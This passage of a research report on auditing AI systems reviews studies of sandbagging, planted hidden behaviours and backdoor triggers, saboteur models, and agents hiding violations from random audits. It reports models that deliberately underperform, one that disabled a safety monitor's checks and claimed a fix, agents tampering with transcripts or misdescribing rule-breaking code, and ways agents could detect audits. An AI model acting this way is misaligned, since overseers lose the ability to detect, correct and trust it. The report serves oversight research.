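Tools that gave access to the model's internals were less useful overall. Averaged over five such tools, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues call part of this problem a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can find relevant evidence but not help the investigator reach the right conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder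 showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Tools can also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those without them, and half of the runs with summaries pursued ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were often irrelevant. However, tools that read the model's internals made a large difference for one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator detected it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

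#### Results by training method

How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The success rate was 22.2% on models that had learned it from sample conversations showing it and had the stronger training. In that second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

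The large gain from text completion came mostly from the models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the weaker training against confessing and 82.6% with the stronger. A developer who tested the tool only on those models would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

#### How generous is the score?

Success is easier with ten guesses than it would be in a real audit, where nobody can tell the auditor which guess is right. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

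*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives some evidence about how often investigators report hidden behaviour that isn't there. A different investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read answers from an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it and had to describe its hidden behaviour or say there was none. It correctly said there was none in 49% of attempts under one prompt and 53% under another. When the prompt told the Llama model not to deny having a goal, the investigator rarely gave the correct answer. Many of its wrong answers were vague, harmless goals that could fit almost any model.

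An auditor can also score low because a model barely shows its hidden behaviour, in which case the failure is weak evidence against her methods. *AuditBench* includes a second set of models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these and accepted only the 7 that showed their behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen model did. The success rates above come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

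### Telling deliberate failure from inability

A model sandbags when it hides what it can do by underperforming in a test. If a model did this in tests of dangerous abilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a game to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Most of the researchers worked at AISI, and the others at Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI.

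The red team supplied five models. Two of them underperformed, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. Both performed normally when given a hidden cue, which let the red team prove that they still had the ability. The other three were benign. The red team gave some of the five models odd but harmless habits to see whether the auditors would treat these as evidence of sandbagging.

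A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. It could compare each model with a small one it knew to be benign. The table gives the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
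| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first stage and two in the second. In the first stage, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Its one correct answer in that stage, about Oak, was partly luck, because the task on which it most suspected Oak was one where Oak performed at full ability.

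These results are poor, but they don't prove that the methods are worse than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right almost a fifth of the time. The probabilities may also be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

#### Reading answers and changing prompts

The team read transcripts, partly with Docent and other automated tools, and looked for mistakes that seemed deliberate. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model. Yew was the trusted small model, altered only to appear larger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so it treated Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

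The auditors also tried many prompts, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a benign one. Oak improved by 8 percentage points on the hacking exercises, which correctly raised their suspicion. But benign models also improved, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses, and the team never found a reliable way to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

In an earlier trial with simpler models, the team used the same methods to catch one of two models that were underperforming on purpose, and wrongly flagged none of the benign models. The benign models had no odd habits, and the model the team caught made obviously intentional mistakes.

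#### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score for one property, such as dishonesty:

*score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b*

Here the h values are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. Suppose a model had only two activations, typically (1, 3) for honest statements and (4, 2) for dishonest ones. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0, these score −2 and 2. A new answer with activations (5, 1) scores 4, so the probe would classify it as dishonest. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and software finds the weights that best separate the examples.

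Unlike anomaly detectors that compare activations with a baseline, a probe must be trained on examples of the behaviour it should detect. To make these examples, the blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, then recorded the model's activations on true and false statements. This works only if a model's activations when it plays a liar resemble its activations when it deliberately fails a test.

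Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The probes were therefore the best evidence in the first stage, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. Some of the harmless habits also set off the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell those false alarms from a real signal.

Maple's scores looked high too, because the team had compared them with a small collection of ordinary conversations. When the researchers used a larger and more varied collection after the game, the difference disappeared.

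To check the probes, the auditors told each model to underperform and watched whether its probe score rose. Oak's didn't, so they discarded that probe. The researchers later confirmed that Oak's score was no higher when it was really sandbagging. Discarding the probe kept it from misleading the auditors but left them without a probe for Oak.

#### Further training

In the second stage, the team took one correct solution to a task, trained a model on it repeatedly, and measured how much the model's performance on the whole task improved. If a single example produces a large gain, the model probably had the ability already. Cedar improved sharply, so the team's estimate rose from 25% to 96%.

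The team ran out of time before it could do this for Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed the model. But Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so the gain would have greatly overstated how much it was holding back.

Further training sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab, which was benign, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Further training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer that only wants to know how capable a model is can train it before testing, without settling whether it was sandbagging. But an auditor checking whether the model conceals things still needs to know, since sandbagging could be a sign of other deception.

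The method also needs a correct example of the task. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that providing one may be impossible for open-ended work, and that outside testers often can't train the models they examine. Training on a different task didn't reliably help, because it left narrow sandbagging like Oak's in place.

### Saboteurs that weren't hiding

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shorter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They didn't train these models to evade the audit. They used two benign versions as controls.

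Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify each of the five models as a saboteur or benign, and he got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur model, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's checks and said it had fixed the problem. Another wrote in its reasoning trace that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

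Without Bowman, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two correctly, but this evidence was obscured when it averaged the scores. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is 2.07, almost the same as for a model with no sabotage. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An auditor who uses such a tool should therefore do the same before looking at any average.

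The benign models made the automated auditor's task harder than usual because they behaved more erratically than the models Anthropic sells. All three saboteurs' average scores would have stood out against those of the public version of Sonnet 4.5. But the saboteurs sometimes damaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They don't claim the same for a model that hides its intentions, makes mistakes that look honest, or behaves well when it recognises a test.

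### Which kinds of access helped?

| What the auditor could use | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers and, in some games, its reasoning | All three open saboteurs caught; success of 52% to 58% with the best *AuditBench* tools | The team without training data missed the hidden objective; transcripts revealed nothing about Cedar |
| Activations | Crucial documents found in 90 minutes; probes pointed to Cedar | Little or no help on most *AuditBench* models; no usable probe for Oak |
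| Training data | All three teams that had it found the hidden objective | Tried in only one game, where a few documents explained everything |
| Further training | Restored the full performance of Cedar and Oak | Also improved some benign models |

These results don't support a simple ranking. The open saboteurs were easy to catch, so finding them through their answers doesn't show that answers alone would expose a model that hides its behaviour. *AuditBench* tested its tools on far more models than the other games did, and its best methods didn't need the model's internals. An auditor with deeper access can still use all the simpler methods, but she has to avoid wasting time on a tool that doesn't help.

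The best of the simpler methods, prefilling and text completion, require control over the exact text that reaches the model, which a commercial service may not allow. The retailer's auditor can talk to the agent and read its log, but she has no training data, no activations and perhaps no way to prefill an answer. Her access is closest to that of the team that missed the hidden objective in these games. Unlike the blue teams, though, she has a million real sessions a month in which the behaviour might appear by itself.

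### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Researchers had trained all these models to misbehave. A behaviour that arises by accident during ordinary training may be harder or easier to find, so success rates from games may not carry over to real audits.

#### Reasons to expect real behaviour to be harder to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour with brief training on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models made this way and found that the subject of the training was easy to identify from the change in their activations, even on unrelated text. An auditor could do well on such models by noticing that something had been added. That might not work if the behaviour had developed gradually along with everything else the model learned.

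Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this more directly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They tried to match how often the models showed each quirk, so that any difference in results would come from the training method. Tools that read the models' internals did well on some versions and badly on others. The more realistic versions, in which the quirk was introduced during a normal stage of training, were often among the hardest to read.

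In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on real users' requests and looked for unexpected behaviour instead of planting any. They tested possible causes by editing the request and sampling 30 new answers. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had probably misled the model.

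They then gave a separate model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two other tools that describe activations. All three types of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because, when a model has a planted quirk, the tools can show a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, which is an obvious clue. In the Gemma case, the cause was already in the request. The tools usually described both the cause and the error but hardly ever the connection between them.

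This is the best evidence that games make these tools look more useful than they are, though the task was different from an auditor's. The predictors had to explain behaviour that was already visible, and a tool that is poor at that could still give an auditor useful hints for finding behaviour she hasn't seen.

#### Reasons to expect real behaviour to be easier to find

The red team directly trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, so the models didn't need to think about it. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own would probably have to work out when to do so and how badly to perform, and an auditor might see this in its reasoning trace. Taylor and Bloom, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, say this may be one reason their game was unrealistically hard. They also suspect that Cedar and Oak had little sense that they were sandbagging, which would explain why the models had nothing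 to confess.

The same point applies to deception probes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that similar models from AISI probably involved little real deception, because training had shaped their behaviour without giving them a belief to hide. If so, a probe that doesn't flag Oak may not be defective, and it might still work on a model that deliberately gives wrong answers.

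Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to study. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that many published test models had become worse at ordinary conversation. Some repeated themselves, and some trained to answer only yes or no could no longer explain a decision. The researchers also applied the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model seems most likely to produce partway through its computation, to 19 of the models from the quirk experiments. It revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their original abilities (the correlation with general knowledge was 0.76). These models were small, and the training method may have affected both their general knowledge and how clearly the quirk showed. Still, the result suggests that a tool could work better on an undamaged commercial model than on a damaged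 test model.

#### How to use the results anyway

The bias in auditing games probably depends on the method being tested. The games are likely to overstate the performance of tools that look for something foreign in a model's activations, because planting a behaviour leaves that kind of trace. They may understate the value of reading a model's reasoning, at least when that reasoning still describes what the model is doing. Taylor and Bloom point out that sandbagging nobody planted could be harder to remove by further training, so the success with Cedar and Oak may not carry over to it.

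Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend trying each auditing tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of them best resembles a future commercial model. An auditor could also look at the lowest success rate as well as the average. For *AuditBench*, these are the 22.2% on the hardest group and the 58.0% for the best tool.

Developers could also build auditing games from faults that arose on their own, as when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries that included instructions to hide mistakes. A developer could give both the faulty model and a version without the fault to auditors who haven't heard about it. The developer would know what the auditors should find, as in any other game, but nobody would have planted the fault.

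## Can an audit rule out a system built to look normal?

Suppose someone has altered the retailer's agent so that it hands over any account when a message contains one meaningless phrase, and nobody types that phrase in March. The altered agent and an unaltered one could then produce the same kind of log, pass the same tests and receive the same audit report. The general argument has three steps:

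1. An audit observes only finitely many situations.
2. A system can respond to a difference between those situations and others.
3. Two systems can therefore agree on everything the auditor observes and differ elsewhere.

### Testing the argument

An audit of an agent that reads free text can't cover every situation, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible messages of 20 words. But the auditor can sometimes rule out a specific harm by checking the software around the model. For example, she might read the code of ordinary payment software and confirm that it rejects every refund larger than the purchase price. If the agent has no other way to pay, she can conclude that no message will produce an excessive refund, even if the model has a hidden behaviour. This works only when a simple rule can define the harm. It can't rule out refunds to impostors, because no simple rule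 can tell whether a customer is an impostor.

A system also can't respond to a difference it doesn't detect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model lacks the abilities needed to scheme, including stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers object that single-session tests miss awareness that builds up across sessions or in stored memory. A model may also not need such awareness if its environment, for instance through leaked credentials, provides access it would otherwise have to find. Redwood Research considers existing tests of covert abilities weak because models probably recognise them and could underperform on purpose.

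Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that if a system can tell apart everything its evaluator can, it can imitate a weaker system without its answers revealing this. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to separate forged identity documents from genuine ones. An agent that can spot the forgeries can pretend that it can't. An agent that can't spot them is unable to fake the skill, because it has to treat a forgery and its genuine counterpart alike, and an evaluator who knows the difference will notice. The evaluator can therefore infer ability from good performance, but not inability from poor performance. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build an economic theory on the same asymmetry, that an agent can hide its capabilities but can't fake ones it lacks.

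Mahran's proof assumes that the system carries nothing over from one test to the next, and that it can work out how to keep up the pretence. Real models may imitate imperfectly, in which case a more perceptive evaluator can help, and several evaluators who notice different things may together detect more than the best of them alone. Harder questions don't help, because they don't change what the evaluator can notice in the answers. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model cooperated.

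The last step of the argument is logically valid, but it shows only that a hidden difference is possible. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce an agent that fails on a single phrase, but researchers have deliberately built models that change their behaviour in response to a hidden cue. So how seriously an auditor should take the possibility depends partly on whether she suspects the people who run the system or only the model.

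### When the operator deceives the auditor

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product built to pass its tests. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to the exhausts of three diesel cars and drove them on American roads, and they published their report in May 2014. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the nonprofit that commissioned the work, had expected to show that American diesels were clean.

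| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre, so at worst the Jetta emitted about 1.5 grams. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but regulators still found high emissions when they retested the cars. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

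The road tests succeeded because they measured the cars in the conditions that mattered, without relying on the cars' own records. The retailer's auditor can do something similar by using customer accounts the retailer can't identify and checking refunds with the payment company. She should be wary of evidence the retailer controls. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades records from 0 to 3 and gives a company's own logs only a 1, because anyone who controls the machine can rewrite them. Having a second AI agent inside the same company check the same logs doesn't solve this.

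The comparison with AI has limits. The Volkswagens polluted on ordinary journeys, so a few drives were enough to reveal it, but a hidden behaviour in an AI agent may be absent from almost every ordinary session. Nitrogen oxide emissions also have a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, while an auditor often needs judgment to decide whether an agent did wrong. Finally, people at Volkswagen knew about the software, so investigators could question them and look for documents.

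If a model conceals something without its operator's involvement, the operator may know no more about it than the auditor does, in which case interviews and penalties for fraud won't help. But an honest operator has good reason to provide logs, allow unannounced tests and share whatever access it has to the model.

### Random samples of real sessions

An auditor who draws real sessions at random from the log removes most signs of an audit, because the customers, orders and tools are all real. The agent must also be unable to tell, before it acts, which sessions she will examine. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, calculate how wrong an audit becomes when this secret leaks:

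*underestimate = (1 − ε) × (rate in unaudited sessions − rate in audited sessions)*

Here ε is the share of sessions audited. Suppose ε is 20%, and the agent misbehaves in 1% of unaudited sessions but never in an audited one. The audit reports a misbehaviour rate of zero, while the true rate across all sessions is 0.8%, or 8,000 sessions a month. If the retailer audits half of all sessions, the true rate falls to 0.5%, but the audit still reports zero, and the larger sample makes that result look more certain.

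In a live experiment with 4,000 sessions, Zhu and colleagues showed that a leak of this kind could make an audit's upper limit on the rate of attempted violations too low. The limit was 19.0%, but the agent attempted violations in 20.5% of sessions. The limit held when the audit was silent. The model was instructed to behave differently under audit, and the researchers haven't established that models do this unprompted.

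If the auditor chooses which sessions to review only after they have ended, the agent can't find out in time to change what it did. This protects the retailer's monthly log review, but not a check that must happen before the agent acts, such as one that decides whether to ask a manager for approval.

Secrecy also doesn't help an auditor find rare triggers. If a trigger appears in one session in 10 million, the retailer will see it about once every ten months, so an auditor who read every session in March would probably not see the behaviour. She could still use the rule of three to put a valid upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs in sessions like these, but she could not tell whether the model has it. If the trigger is a date next January, the behaviour will not appear in any session this year.

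### The cryptographic limit

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can plant a behaviour that no feasible amount of testing from outside will find, even if the auditor designs her tests cleverly.

The proof assumes that whoever plants the behaviour controls the training and that the auditor's computing power is limited to realistic levels. It also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can feasibly forge the digital signatures that protect online payments. For some simple kinds of model, the researchers proved that even an auditor with the weights and training data couldn't find the planted behaviour. They did not prove this for large language models, and the result isn't evidence that such behaviour arises by accident.

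Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues asked in 2024 when defence is possible. In their game, an attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on one trigger and behaves normally almost everywhere else. The defender receives the changed function and one input, and has to say whether the input is the trigger. The trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker can't pick one that is easy to hide.

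One defence is to train a fresh model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs. The trigger is so rare that it almost certainly won't appear among them, so the fresh model won't learn the exception. If the two models later disagree on an input, the defender flags it. Christiano and colleagues proved that defending against such triggers is feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently in this way. It is also feasible for decision trees, which are probably harder to learn, but under a further cryptographic assumption it isn't feasible for programs in general.

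Large language models can carry out very general computations, so the favourable results may not cover them. In the example deployment, a fresh model trained on the agent's answers would also disagree with the agent on many harmless requests, and each disagreement would be a false alarm.

It may be possible to remove a planted behaviour without finding it. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues proved that this can work when the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern, though the correct answers in customer service probably don't.

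### Detecting harm before or after it happens

A common reply to this argument is that a hidden behaviour matters only if it eventually causes harm, and the harmful act may leave evidence. The altered agent looks normal in March, but when someone types the trigger phrase, the log will show an account being transferred to a stranger.

This helps most when the harm is reversible and each instance is small. Suppose the auditor reviews a random 1% of sessions and recognises 90% of the violations in them. Each violation has a 0.9% chance of being discovered, so on average she finds the first after about 111 have occurred. If each is an $80 overpayment, the retailer loses about $8,900 and may recover some of it. If each is a stolen account, about 111 customers are harmed. Finding even the first case may be too late if the agent has told a violent man where his former wife now lives. *Regulating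 AI Agents* (2026) warns that switching an agent off or trying to undo its actions may not work when those actions are irreversible.

Auditors also need evidence that the system has not altered or destroyed. In the Hugging Face investigation, at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment on cheating in programming tasks in which all records were stored outside the agents' reach. The agents' own reports were unreliable, since 22% described rule-breaking code as compliant, but the researchers could check them against what the agents had done.

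Even complete records of a system's actions don't always show which actions are harmful. *Loss of oversight* describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum level of oversight that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. An agent that slightly favours one supplier across thousands of purchases may leave a full record in which no single purchase looks wrong.

Finding harm afterwards can also be expensive. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents, and its review of old records was reportedly costing over $500,000 a day, according to *When AI agents slip the leash* in The Indian Express.

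#### Stopping the act first

An action that could cause irreversible harm has to be checked before it happens. The retailer could have a detector review every change of phone number or email address and hold suspicious ones for a person to approve. With 20,000 such changes a month and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 200 honest customers would have to wait, and staff could review their cases in ten hours at three minutes each. Holding 1% of all sessions would delay about 10,000 customers, so advance checks are practical mainly for a short list of dangerous actions.

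Some harm also has warning signs. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should have flagged an OpenAI agent when it was refused access to Australian Medicare data and then tried another route. A monitor could apply that rule without predicting what the agent might do next. But a behaviour that goes from normal to harmful in one permitted step gives no such warning.

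### Gans and Holden's model of random audits

An audit can also be useful without finding hidden behaviour, if the risk of discovery deters an agent from misbehaving. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that punishment deters a crime when the expected penalty outweighs the gain. A large penalty can therefore make up for rare inspections. *Audit Games* (2013) extended this approach to organisations such as hospitals, where an auditor and a potential violator each respond to the other.

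*ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit companies that train models for clients, shows how large a penalty must be to deter false records. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 records has a 5% chance of catching one false record. If the company keeps its gain only when it escapes detection, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. With ten false records, the chance of detection rises to about 41%, and a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough. This assumes that someone can enforce the penalty.

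*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents that can hide misconduct and alter records. In its model, a provider sets an agent's training objective and audits the agent at random. The agent understands the rules and chooses between authorised behaviour and a violation, which it can spend effort hiding. Limited wealth restricts how large a penalty can be for people, but an AI provider writes the agent's objective, so it can set a penalty much larger than the loss of the reward.

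#### Why more auditing can mean better hiding

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. The penalty is 100 points, and an agent that obeys earns nothing. An audit finds the evidence of an open violation 90% of the time. The agent can reduce this to 30% with 5 points of effort.

| Gain from the violation | Audit rate | Payoff if open | Payoff if hidden | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
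| 10 | 5% | 5.5 | 3.5 | Violates openly |
| 10 | 20% | −8 | −1 | Obeys |
| 15 | 5% | 10.5 | 8.5 | Violates openly |
| 15 | 20% | −3 | 4 | Violates and hides it |

For example, the final payoff is 15 − 5 − (20% × 30% × 100), or 4. The higher audit rate deters the agent with less to gain. The other agent still violates the rule but now hides the evidence, so an audit of one of its sessions finds the violation 30% of the time instead of 90%. A retailer could see fewer violations per audited session because they are better hidden, and wrongly conclude that behaviour has improved.

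#### When rare audits are enough

Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- Some evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't learn in advance which actions the provider will audit.
- The provider can make the penalty large enough.

In the invented example, even a 5% audit rate would be enough to deter the second agent from hiding if the penalty were 1,000. The agent would lose 20 points by hiding, 5 in effort and 15 in expected penalties, and gain only 15.

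If the agent can erase the evidence completely, the size of the penalty no longer matters. The agent loses 5 points by hiding the violation and gains 15 from committing it, so it comes out 10 points ahead. The provider then has to make the agent lose more points by hiding, or make the violation less attractive. One way is to give credit for stopping. For example, the agent could earn 12 points for reporting that it couldn't complete the task properly, which is more than the 10 it would get by cheating and hiding it.

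Gans and Holden say these conditions identify what failed before the Hugging Face breach, in which agents attacked other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained their answers. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) considers telling agents that nobody will detect cheating, which would remove the reason for the attacks but invite more cheating. The paper also discusses decoys, such as false credentials that raise an alarm when an agent uses them. Decoys could make agents more cautious and could expose an intruder before it reached anything real.

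#### How far the model applies

The theoretical model comes from a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it assumes that agents respond to penalties as the provider intends. An AI model may learn something from training other than the objective its developer wrote. An agent that follows a planted instruction whenever it sees a trigger isn't weighing risks, so no penalty will deter it. The retailer also can't fine its agent and can only report a violation to the developer, who might then train the next version differently.

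There is little experimental evidence on how agents respond to auditors, and it is mixed. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), researchers told agents that a human auditor was reviewing their chat channel. The agents posted about their own tasks twice as often, which broke the channel's rule, and many seemed to be reporting problems to the auditor. They also cheated slightly less, though that comparison was exploratory. The agents may have seen the auditor as someone to talk to rather than a threat.

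More auditing can also fail when there are too few people to review the results. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies regulators and firms, and finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterrence. If people must review every flag, flags beyond what they can handle don't make punishment more likely.

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen propose an approach that needs no punishment. The developer makes tests and real tasks indistinguishable to the system, so a misaligned system either reveals itself in a test or behaves well in real use because it might be in a test. However, current models often recognise tests, and the tests would still miss any trigger they don't include.

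### What white-box access and training history add

Two systems that behave identically may still differ inside, so white-box access gives the auditor another chance to tell them apart. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes this as more promising than watching behaviour alone. But a tool that reads activations may also give the same result for a harmless state and a dangerous one, and Mahran's argument then applies to the tool as well. A clean reading therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous state that the tool can't distinguish from a harmless one.

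These tools seem to work best when the auditor can compare the model with an earlier version. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an argument that activation oracles can find behaviours from an identifiable round of extra training, because an earlier model without the behaviour exists. Behaviours that emerge in the first, general stage of training, or gradually over many later stages, are harder to find.

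The model's training history bears on a different part of the problem, which is how likely a hidden behaviour was in the first place. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that someone planted a rare trigger in the agent. A month of clean sessions barely changes this, because she would expect clean sessions either way. Now suppose she examines the full training records and finds nothing, and she believes that such an examination would expose a planted trigger 80% of the time. Her estimate falls to about 0.2%:

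*new odds = old odds × chance of a clean result with a trigger / chance of a clean result without one = 1/99 × 0.2/1 ≈ 1/495*

Somebody who plants a behaviour in a system may also falsify its training records, so the auditor needs a reason to trust those records. In ReplayAudit, the company seals its records of a training run, and the auditor repeats selected parts of the run to check whether the results match. This is better evidence than a description of the training, but it covers only the run that the company recorded.

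Accurate records also can't rule out a behaviour that nobody planted. Training may have produced it from millions of examples that would each look harmless to an auditor. She could still search the data for likely causes and test the model on them, but she would first have to think of the right ones.
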